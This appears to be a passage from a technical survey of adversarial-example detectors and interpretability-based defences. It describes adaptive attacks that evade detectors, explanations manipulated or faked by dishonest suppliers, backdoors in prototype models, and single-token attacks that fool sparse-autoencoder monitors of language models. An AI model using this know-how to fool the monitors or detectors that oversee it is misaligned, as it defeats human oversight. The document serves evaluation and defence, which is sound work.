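The fingerprints changed a lot under attack. The time between packets ranked 33rd in importance for unaltered traffic, but second under FGSM and fourth under PGD. However, the published values for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 entries, so one set is probably a copying error.

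These results may not carry over to a working network. The attacks changed the list of entries directly, and the paper describes no check that real traffic could produce the altered values. This matters because impossible combinations of values may be easier to detect. The paper's formula also takes fingerprints only from malicious traffic. If the 10,000 unaltered test inputs were all malicious too, the 45 false alarms don't measure the false alarm rate on harmless traffic, which makes up most of what a network carries.

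Sharma and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier but did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to keep the fingerprint normal.

### Finding the altered inputs with EnsembleSHAP

An alarm is more useful if it also shows what the attacker changed. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, published a method for this in March. It works with voting classifiers like Levine and Feizi's, in which a model labels many random selections of the inputs and the most frequent label wins. The importance of input i is

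score of i = (1 ÷ d) × (share of the selections containing i that vote for the winning label),

where d is the number of inputs. The classifier has already collected the votes, so computing the scores takes only about 0.03 seconds more.

Suppose a message has four words, A to D, and each selection contains two of them. The selections AB, AC, AD and BC vote "harmless", while BD and CD vote "spam". All three selections with A vote "harmless", the winning label, so A scores 0.25. B and C score 0.17 each, and D scores 0.08. The scores add up to 0.67, the winning label's share of the vote.

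An attacker can change only the votes of selections that contain an altered input, so the altered inputs tend to score highly for the new label. From this, Wang and Jia derive a minimum number of altered inputs that must appear among the highest-scoring ones. The guarantee has four conditions:

- The classifier votes over random selections of a fixed size.
- The attacker alters at most T inputs.
- The attack succeeds in changing the winning label.
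- The defender computes the minimum from the unaltered input, with enough random selections for the chosen confidence (10,000 selections and 99 percent in the main tests).

The last condition matters while the system runs because a defender who receives a suspicious input doesn't have the unaltered version, so they can't compute the minimum for that input. They can only compute it for test data and assume that new inputs are similar.

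For images, Wang and Jia treat each square of 14 by 14 pixels as one input and report the top 5 percent of squares. The table gives the average percentage of altered squares that should be among those reported.

| Images | Accuracy without attack | 1 altered square | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 90 | 77 | 64 |
| ImageNette | 94 | 96 | 89 | 84 |
| ImageNet-100 | 70 | 86 | 74 | 63 |

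One step in the printed proof doesn't hold in general, because it assumes that a class must gain votes to become the winner. Suppose three classes have 50, 40 and 10 percent of the votes, and an attacker moves 11 percentage points from the first class to the third. The second class then wins by 40 percent to 39 without gaining any votes, so the altered inputs' scores for it don't have to rise. These image collections have 10 or 100 classes, so the same problem can arise, and the percentages given by the formula are not yet a proven minimum.

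EnsembleSHAP also can't show whether an attack has happened, because every image has a highest-scoring 5 percent, whether or not it was altered. A defender could remove the highest-scoring parts of an input and see whether the label changes, but the label can change for unaltered inputs too. Removing the top 10 percent of words changed the label of 90.5 percent of attacked news stories and 17.5 percent of unaltered ones. For film reviews, the figures were 98 and 60 percent.

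The theorem applies to every possible change to at most T inputs, so it is intended to cover attackers who know about the method. Wang and Jia's experiments used existing attacks that are not designed to keep the altered words' scores low.

### SAEgis

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, from May 2026, describes SAEgis, a detector that uses activations. It watches a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, while the model describes an image. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, learned a dictionary of 32,768 features from 500,000 ordinary training examples. The model processes an image as a grid of positions, and each feature gets a score for the whole image:

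score = (highest activation at any position) × ln(1 + number of positions where the feature is active).

A feature with a peak of 2 that is active at 9 positions scores 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6. At 99 positions, it scores about 9.2, only twice as much. With the logarithm, both strong local changes and faint widespread ones contribute to the score.

The detector then works as follows:

1. Average each feature's score over 100 attacked images and over 800 clean ones, and subtract the clean average from the attacked average.
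2. Keep the 256 features with the largest differences.
3. For a new image, count how many of the 256 are active at each position, and average the counts over all positions.
4. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold, which 2 percent of a separate set of 100 clean images exceed.

The basic version uses the count from the projection layer, which passes image information to the language model. A stronger version averages the counts from that layer and two layers in the part of the model that processes the image.

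The developers compared SAEgis with a simpler baseline that has no dictionary. The baseline averages a layer's activations over clean images and over attacked ones, then checks which average a new image's activations are closer to. A third detector, PIP, prompts the model with an irrelevant question about the image and classifies the resulting attention patterns.

The tests used two collections of everyday images and one of medical images, with three attacks that use public models to create altered images. Each test had 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The table shows the average percentage of attacks caught, then the average percentage of clean images that raised a false alarm, both calculated from the published results.

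| Detector | Same data and attack | New data | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler baseline, three layers | 98.6 / 2.4 | 99.9 / 47.4 | 96.8 / 0.7 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.0 / 2.2 | 96.2 / 7.8 | 95.8 / 1.3 |
| SAEgis, projection layer only | 89.9 / 1.7 | 85.3 / 7.5 | 40.7 / 2.0 |
| PIP | 92.4 / 2.0 | 70.4 / 2.0 | 83.2 / 2.0 |

On familiar data, the simpler baseline caught slightly more attacks than SAEgis with about as many false alarms. The dictionary helped most when the images came from a new source, where the baseline raised false alarms on almost half of the clean images. But on these images SAEgis also far exceeded its 2 percent target for false alarms. In the worst case, with features and a threshold from medical images, it raised false alarms on 22 percent of clean everyday images. PIP stayed within the target but missed about three in ten attacks.

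The choice of layer matters most for new attacks. When the developers chose features using an older attack and tested them on two newer ones, the projection layer alone caught only 41 percent of attacks, while the first image layer alone caught 90.5 percent. The developers suggest that attacks affect an image's overall meaning in different ways but leave similar fine patterns, which the early layers represent. The simpler baseline was also weak with the projection layer alone, and combining layers fixed that too.

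Some failures occur because the threshold was set using different images. Clean images from a new source may activate more of the 256 features than the original ones did, which causes false alarms, or fewer, which lets attacks through. A hospital could reduce both problems by resetting the threshold with clean scans from each new scanner. Resetting it wouldn't help when clean and attacked images have overlapping counts, as happened with some new attacks.

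The developers chose the layers and the number of features using one of the tests they report, so their results may slightly overstate how well SAEgis works. They also tried to detect attacks from the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, but it hardly differed between clean and attacked images. They did not test SAEgis against attackers who knew about it.

A detector can also do well in such tests without using the model's internals. *FeatureLens*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), computes 51 statistics from the image alone, such as the strength of its fine detail and edges. It classified 97.8 to 99.75 percent of images correctly for familiar attacks and 86.17 to 99.6 percent for unfamiliar ones. The main attacks in its tests target image classifiers and are not designed to evade the detector.

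### Why robust detection is hard

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an attack is nearly as hard as classifying the altered input correctly if the attacker can choose the worst possible change. Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that may refuse to answer. The detector is robust on an image if it classifies the original correctly and either correctly classifies or refuses every version altered by at most ε.

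Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never refuses and is robust within half the budget:

1. Run the detector on the altered image, and use its answer if it gives one.
2. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 of the altered image for one that it accepts, and use that answer.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong answer within that distance. The same argument also works when distance is measured by the number of changed pixels, so a detector robust to 10 changed pixels implies a classifier robust to 5.

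The search would take far too long in practice, but the result is a useful check on published claims. Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector is said to have 90 percent robust accuracy against changes of 8 brightness steps. That would imply a classifier with 90 percent robust accuracy against changes of 4 steps, but the best one known at the time reached about 79 percent. Tramèr found that the results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already cast doubt on ten detectors.

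The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches only attackers who don't know about it. So the results for SAEgis and the fingerprint detector can be correct even if neither detector is robust in Tramèr's sense.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Laboratory tests often use equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, but attacks are rare in most real systems. Suppose that 100 of a million inputs are attacked, and a detector catches 90 percent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. It raises

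0.90 × 100 = 90 real alarms and

0.02 × 999,900 = 19,998 false ones.

When an alarm goes off, the chance of an attack is only 1 in 223, up from 1 in 10,000. The false-alarm rate would have to fall a great deal before most alarms were real.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,998 | 90 | 0.4% |
| 0.45%, as for the fingerprint detector | 4,500 | 90 | 2% |
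| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Catching every attack would add only ten real alarms, so reducing false alarms matters much more here.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The example was a network with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop responding to them.

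A defender can improve these odds by checking only inputs where a wrong answer would do serious harm. If half of the 100 attacks fall among 10,000 such inputs, the same detector raises 45 real alarms and 199 false ones, so 18 percent of the alarms are real.

### Responding to an alarm

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The right response depends on its cost and how much harm an attack would do. In the example, a defender makes 20,088 responses to stop at most 90 attacks. If each response costs $5, the total is about $100,000, so stopping an attack has to be worth at least $1,116.

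Having a person review every alarm would take about 335 hours at one minute per case. The reviewers would see 222 false alarms for every real one, and might stop looking carefully. They also may not be able to see the alteration, so a radiologist should measure the nodule again without seeing the model's outline, instead of trying to judge whether someone altered the scan.

A fast detector can screen every input and pass only the suspicious ones to a slower detector. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are attacks, and each detector catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 2 percent of normal inputs. If their mistakes are independent, 81 real alarms and about 400 false ones remain after both checks, so about one alarm in six is real. In practice, the mistakes may not be independent, because an unusual but unaltered image may set off both detectors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For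 Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade of this kind for Google's Gemini models, with two thresholds on the first detector's score. Inputs that score between the thresholds go to the second detector, so moving the thresholds changes how much extra computation the cascade needs.

The system can take a second measurement. This is easy for a car, whose camera takes another picture a moment later, but hard for a hospital if 20,000 patients have to return. The second measurement also must not contain the attacker's change. Stripes on the back of a van will appear in the next frame too, so the car needs a different kind of sensor, such as radar. If someone altered a stored scan, the hospital can fetch the original from the scanner.

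**Refusing to answer** would mean turning away 19,998 unaltered inputs and still answering 10 altered ones. This is acceptable when there is an easy alternative, such as typing a PIN after face recognition fails, but dangerous when a car has to keep driving. A few users may also get most of the refusals, since images from an unfamiliar source can cause many more false alarms. An attacker could also trigger refusals on purpose to make the system unusable.

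**Repairing the model.** In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) defend a model that identifies types of radio signal. After detecting an attack, they compute Shapley values, remove the parts of the signal with negative values and retrain the model on attacked examples with the same parts missing. If most alarms were false, a defender would need to confirm the attack first, because otherwise unaltered signals could determine which parts to remove.

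A service can also wait for several alarms from the same account before it acts. An honest user who sends 50 ordinary inputs will cause one false alarm on average and, if the alarms are independent, five or more only about 0.3 percent of the time. An attacker who sends 50 altered inputs while searching for one that works would cause about 45 alarms. Like query monitoring, this approach misses a transfer attack that arrives as a single image. It would also wrongly flag a clinic whose scanner sets off the detector every time.

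## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Some detectors in the previous section caught nearly every attack in their tests, but those attacks were not designed to avoid detection. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Defenders should expect such attacks, because an attacker can read the paper describing a defence, run its code or learn from failed attempts.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds 10. A standard attack finds an altered image with a margin of −5 and a detector score of 14, so the detector catches it. Within the same budget there may be another altered image with a margin of −1 and a detector score of 8, which would fool the model without raising an alarm. The standard attack isn't designed to find that image because it only minimizes the margin. A 100 percent detection rate against this attack is therefore weak evidence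 that no such images exist.

### The record from 2017 to 2020

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers who didn't know about the detector, attackers who knew how it was trained but not its weights, and attackers who knew everything about it. Attackers with full knowledge could evade all ten. One defence was an MNIST classifier trained to put altered images in a separate class. It caught 98.5 percent of attacks built on the undefended model. But attacks built on the defended model succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger than those that fooled the undefended one.

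The most resistant detector ran the network 30 times, switching off random units each time, and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. It seemed fairly strong against the first adaptive attack, which combined the classifier and the detector in one objective. The detector still caught 60 percent of the altered images, but the scale of its variation measure had made the objective hard to optimise. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random versions of the network and looked for a change that made all of them give the same wrong answer. This evaded the detector 98 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as without the defence, but people still couldn't see them.

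*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) attacked nine defences from a single conference, staying within the limits each was claimed to withstand. According to the short history in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of them relied on gradient masking, and all seven failed.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences to see whether the better tests had produced better defences, and they got past all of them. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8 brightness steps.

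| Defence | Measure | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the largest activations in each layer, with adversarial training | Accuracy | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Checking how noise changes the class scores | Attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| Hiding random pixels and reconstructing the image, with adversarial training | Accuracy | 50% | 32% |
| A separate adversarially trained detector for each class | Robust accuracy | 30% | 11% |

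The defence in the first row deliberately masks the gradient by making the model's output jump at tiny changes to the input. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by estimating the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations.

The noise detector worked on the attacks its developers had tried because those attacks produced images that were either unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until the model gave both images nearly the same scores. The detector caught only 10 or 17 percent of these altered inputs, depending on the settings. When they also kept the scores close under random noise, it caught none.

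They had expected the defence in the last row to survive, because its developers seemed to have done everything right. But the original attack used part of its budget on detectors that an attacker doesn't need to fool. An attack aimed at one wrong class at a time, and only at that class's detector, brought the figure down to 11 percent.

Two of these defences were also worse than adversarial training alone. The architecture in the third row reaches more than 40 percent with adversarial training and no reconstruction step, so adding that step reduced robustness.

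### Building an adaptive test

The failures suggest a procedure that a defender can apply to their own system:

1. **State what the defence relies on.** The statement should be specific enough to be false, such as "altered images activate these 256 features more than clean images do".
2. **Find the parts that matter.** A complicated defence often depends on one or two components, and an attack on those is simpler and stronger than an attack on everything at once.
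3. **Put the defence into the attack's objective.** For a detector with score D and threshold τ, the tester looks for a permitted change that minimises

   margin + c × max(0, D − τ).

4. **Check the objective.** A better value should always mean that the attack is closer to success.
5. **Add a test that needs no gradients**, such as a random search, in case the defence masks them.
6. **When an attack fails, find out why and try another.**

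In the opening example, τ is 10. With c = 2, the value is −5 + 2 × 4 = 3 for the image that triggers the alarm and −1 + 0 = −1 for the image that avoids it, so the attack selects the second image. With c = 0.5, the values are −3 and −1, so the attack selects the first image, which the detector catches. Testers therefore have to try several values of c.

Step 6 includes looking for mistakes in the test's code. One of the thirteen defences came with its own version of projected gradient descent, which didn't take the gradient's sign. In one setting, the attack succeeded on 8.5 percent of images with one loss and over 32 percent with another. Tramèr and colleagues noticed the fault because these two losses normally give similar results.

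No fixed program can replace this work, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. The table shows the first and third steps applied to three defences from earlier sections.

| Defence | What it relies on | What an adaptive test should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-value fingerprints | Altered traffic has unusual Shapley values. | Wrong answers with a fingerprint error below the alarm threshold |
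| SAEgis | Altered images activate certain dictionary features. | Wrong answers with a normal number of those features active |
| *Dyslexify* | Written text reaches the output mainly through the heads it switches off. | Words, typefaces and positions that still mislead the edited model |

### Recent re-evaluations

Testing has not improved everywhere since 2020. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences for models that locate objects in a scene. An adaptive attack easily bypassed one defence, SAC, while another, PAD, held up. The paper attributes this to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes gradient-based optimisation hard. Gradient masking works the same way, so PAD still needs a strong test that doesn't use gradients. The paper's explanation for some defences is more reassuring. They look for properties a patch needs to work, so an attacker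 who removes those properties weakens the patch.

Defences against attackers who query a service have a similar history. One leading method slightly changes the scores the service returns without changing the winning class, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) showed in February that adaptive attacks can bypass it. In October, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reported that a new defence did better than this method against two adaptive attacks. The paper compares the defences by whichever attack succeeded more often, which is good practice. However, one attack averages many answers to cancel out randomness, and the new defence adds a fixed bias that averaging can't remove. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the other attack, because this one hardly tests what the defence relies on.

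*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) says adaptive testing of language-model defences is worse than the testing of image defences was a decade earlier, partly because many developers reuse fixed lists of known attacks. A defence can pass such a test by recognising the attacks on the list.

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have withstood adaptive tests, though it has the drawbacks described in the section on repairs. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still found no single defence that was practical for large models, came with guarantees and withstood the range of attacks that deployed image-and-text systems face.

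### Attributions that change while the prediction stays the same

An attacker can also try to change the explanation of a model's prediction. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) credit Ghorbani and colleagues with introducing such attacks in 2019. The model predicts the same class for the altered input, but the attribution map highlights different pixels. A doctor could then see a correct diagnosis with a misleading account of where the disease is.

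The reason is geometric. A gradient measures the slope of the model's output, and a slope can change greatly where the height hardly changes. Take a model with two inputs and the score

s = 3 + 0.5x₂ + 0.01 × sin(100x₁).

At x₁ = 0, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so a gradient map shows x₁ as the more important input. Raising x₁ by 0.0157 changes the score by only 0.01, but the gradient for x₁ falls to 0, so the map now shows x₁ as unimportant.

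If λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, moving the input by ε can change the gradient by up to λ × ε. Here λ is 100, so moving the input by 0.0157 could change the gradient by up to 1.57. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues attributed manipulable explanations to this kind of curvature. Possible remedies are therefore to train a model whose output curves less or to average the gradient over many nearby inputs.

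Integrated gradients would resist this particular trick. With a baseline of 0, they give x₁ a score of at most 0.01, because the ripple never adds more than that to the output. But Pesce and colleagues changed integrated gradients on real image networks too, along with plain gradients and a method based on Shapley values. Their attack needs only the model's predictions and explanations:

1. Find the class with the second-highest score for the original image, and choose an image that the model assigns to that class with high confidence.
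2. Ask for an explanation of the second image, and select the colour values that contribute most to its class.
3. Blend a small share of those values into the original image, leaving the rest alone.

If the other image's share is 6 percent, a value of 0.80 in the original and 0.20 in the other image becomes 0.94 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.764. Mixing images this way changed the explanations far more than random noise did, and it worked better on a vision transformer than on a ResNet-18. Pesce and colleagues tried shares from 3 to 15 percent, and the largest changes to the images could be quite visible.

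### Wrong predictions with plausible explanations

For a defender, the more worrying attack changes the prediction and keeps the explanation normal. Someone who checks suspicious answers by looking at the heat map would then find nothing wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, treat this as a single optimisation problem:

minimise [loss for the wrong class] + λ × [squared difference between the attribution map and the map the attacker wants],

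with a limit on the change to any pixel. Here λ sets how much the explanation matters. The attacker can use the original image's map as the target, so that the altered image seems to get its label for the usual reasons. Zhang and colleagues report that such attacks worked against four kinds of explanation, including in a test on skin cancer diagnosis.

A test like this can easily give a false result, for example with gradient maps. To change such a map, an attack needs the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a network of rectified linear units, so the obvious attack fails. Zhang and colleagues made it work by replacing the units' abrupt change of slope with a smooth curve while computing the attack.

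They suggest that these attacks are possible because an explanation covers only part of what the model does, so an attacker can change the prediction without changing the explanation map. They also found that an image made to deceive one kind of explanation rarely deceives another, so a defender could compare several. However, an attacker who knows about the comparison can include every map in the attack's objective. Explanations also disagree when there is no attack. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A detector based on disagreement would have to allow for this to avoid constant false alarms.

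### Models built to mislead an inspector

The attacks described so far change an input. Someone who supplies or retrains the model can also change the model itself, which matters to a hospital that buys a model and relies on its explanations to check it.

SHAP and LIME, another popular explanation method, run the model on many artificial variations of an input, which often look unlike real data. A dishonest supplier can build a model that recognises these variations and applies a harmless rule to them but not to real inputs. For instance, a lending model might decide real applications by race but artificial ones by income, so income alone would appear in the explanation. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this deception in 2020. An auditor can look for it by comparing the model's decisions on pairs of real applicants who are alike in everything but race.

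The pictures that show what a feature responds to have a similar weakness. Software usually makes them by starting from random noise and changing the image step by step to raise the feature's activation. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, retrained models so that along this path, which real photographs don't occupy, the gradient points towards an image of the attacker's choice:

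gradient = γ × (chosen image − current image).

If each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, only about half a percent of the original distance is left after 50 steps. A second part of the training loss keeps the model's activations on real images nearly the same. In small networks the chosen image appeared almost perfectly, while in larger ones the pictures took on only some of its colours, textures or layout. Bareeva and colleagues were able to change the picture for a CLIP feature that responds to assault rifles. They also propose a simple way to recover what a feature really responds to. Looking at the real photographs that activate a feature most is a useful check, although earlier work had shown that retraining can change which photographs those are.

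Some developers build models that are meant to explain themselves, so that no separate explanation is needed. A prototype-based network compares parts of an image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes, and adds up the similarities to choose a class. It can then show a user that a wing in the photograph resembles a stored wing. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced each prototype in a bird classifier with the part of a car photograph that had the most similar internal representation, then briefly retrained the classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent on bird species.

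| Network | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.7 |

In one case, the model's main explanation for identifying a least auklet, a small seabird, was that the bird's eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. Two things can be close in a network's internal representation without looking alike to people, so even a sensible-looking match between two wings is weak evidence of how the model works.

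Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in prototype-based models for skin lesions and bone X-rays. A small patch in the corner of an image changed the prediction about 85 percent of the time. In one version the patch barely changed the explanation, and in another it changed the explanation to hide the real cause. The attack worked best on skin lesions, where the patch changed 91.0 percent of predictions and accuracy on images without the patch fell only from 87.6 to 87.5 percent.

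They expect concept bottleneck models to resist both attacks better. These models first predict named concepts, such as "black wing", and then use them to choose a class. People label the concepts in the training data, so there are no stored image parts to replace, and an inspector can compare each named concept with the image. This argument rests on the models' design and is weaker for newer versions in which software generates the concepts and their labels.

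### Sparse-autoencoder readings

A monitor that uses a sparse autoencoder depends on the dictionary features staying steady when the meaning of an input does. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma and Llama language models by changing or adding one token, a word or part of a word. They measured

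overlap = (features among the k strongest for both texts) ÷ k.

If 50 features are active for each text and 12 are the same, the overlap is 0.24.

One adversarial token reduced the overlap with the original text's features to roughly 20 to 30 percent. When Li and colleagues targeted the features of an unrelated text, one token could nearly double the overlap with those features. They could also switch more than 60 percent of selected features on or off, and about 90 percent when they only tried to switch features off. The attack failed to activate features that were almost inactive beforehand, probably because nothing activates them.

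Some of the instability occurs even without an attacker. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to between 66 and 73 percent, but didn't switch any of the selected features on or off. A monitor that tracks a few well-chosen features may therefore be stable in normal use but still easy to evade.

The attack seemed to change the model itself much less than it changed the dictionary reading. Li and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the model's own activations to recognise properties such as whether a request was harmful. After the attack, these classifiers missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases than before. Li and colleagues had designed the attack against the dictionary, so this result doesn't show that a defender should use the simple classifiers instead. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks have bypassed leading defences that read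 a language model's activations directly.

These experiments show that a dictionary can be much easier to manipulate than the model it describes, which makes it more urgent to test SAEgis against attackers who adapt to it. The experiments used text, so they don't show that SAEgis would fail on images.

### What to publish and what to show users

An attacker can learn which parts of an image matter from the same explanation that helps a doctor check a diagnosis. Engineers can use a published circuit to decide what to repair, but attackers can also use it to find weaknesses.

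The main argument for openness is that outsiders find faults that developers miss. Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences, and without it the missing sign in one attack would have been very hard to find. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because nobody had released the code. But publishing code isn't always enough. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues selected 211 papers on defences with public code and could get the code to run for only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

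Keeping a defence's weights secret also protects it less than it seems to. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the dropout detector on MNIST without its weights, they trained their own copy on different images, and 90 percent of the attacks on the copy also worked on the original. Making the changes 15 percent larger raised this to 98 percent.

The argument for withholding details of a defence is that they save an attacker time, and sometimes that is all the attacker needs. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes defences for language models that look up documents before answering. One layer used published detectors with fixed thresholds, and an attacker who had read the specification could defeat it. Hiding the thresholds would have made the attack harder, but the detectors would still have been weak because they fail as soon as someone knows the thresholds.

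Explanations shown to users carry a similar risk. The attack by Pesce and colleagues uses only explanations and predictions, and the attack guided by Shapley values uses attributions to choose which pixels to change. But an attacker can often compute explanations on a substitute model. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, attacks worked nearly as well when an open model, rather than the commercial target, identified the important regions, so hiding explanations would probably have helped little there. It may help more when no good substitute exists.

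Automation could make published details of a defence easier to exploit. Carlini and colleagues gave language-model agents the paper and code for each defence and asked them to break it. One agent succeeded on 75 percent of 24 defences that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises, but on only 13 percent of the real implementations, where the best result was 21 percent. Giving the agents a paper that described a successful attack made no significant difference. The agent that did best on the exercises used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Today's models are far better at programming, so a published attack may now help them much more. The same tools could also let defenders run many more adaptive tests before release.

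On balance, the evidence favours publishing how a defence works and giving independent testers full access. Keeping thresholds and weights private is a reasonable extra obstacle if the defence also passes a test in which the attacker has them. Researchers who find a new attack can warn the developers before submitting a paper, as Tramèr and colleagues did. An attacker could find a circuit in a public model without help, so publishing it mainly saves them work. Publishing a circuit in a private model gives them information they couldn't otherwise get, so the case for telling the owner first is stronger.

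A service that explains its predictions could show ordinary users a rough outline of the important region and give exact scores only to staff who need them. To test whether this helps, it could give two teams of testers the same number of queries, show one team the exact scores and the other only the outline, and compare how often each team's attacks succeed.

### A checklist for interpretability-based defences

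1. **What exactly is the claim?** It should name the attacker's goal, access and perturbation budget. It should also say whether the attacker changes inputs or supplies the model.
2. **What does the defence rely on?** If the developers can't put it in one sentence, nobody can design a test against it.
3. **Did the tests include an attack on that assumption?** A high success rate against standard attacks alone is weak evidence.
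4. **Did the attacker have the whole defence?** That includes the detector, the dictionary, the edited components and the thresholds.
5. **Did anyone try an attack without gradients?** This matters most when the developers say that the defence makes gradients hard to follow.
6. **Did someone other than the developers run the tests?** If not, the code and the trained model should at least be available and should run.
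7. **What happens to ordinary inputs?** The report should give false alarms as well as detections, and accuracy on unaltered data, including data from a new source.
8. **Does the interpretability add anything?** Compare the defence with a simpler one, such as blurring text or a linear classifier on the activations, and with random choices of features or heads.
9. **Is the explanation itself stable?** Test it with harmless changes, such as synonyms or slight noise, and then with changes designed to alter it. For attributions, the report should also state the baseline and the other settings.
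10. **Could the explanation look right for the wrong reason?** Check it by changing the supposed cause in real inputs and seeing whether the prediction changes.
11. **What remains after the strongest attack?** A defence that reduces successful attacks from 90 to 40 percent may be worth having, as long as nobody describes it as a solution.
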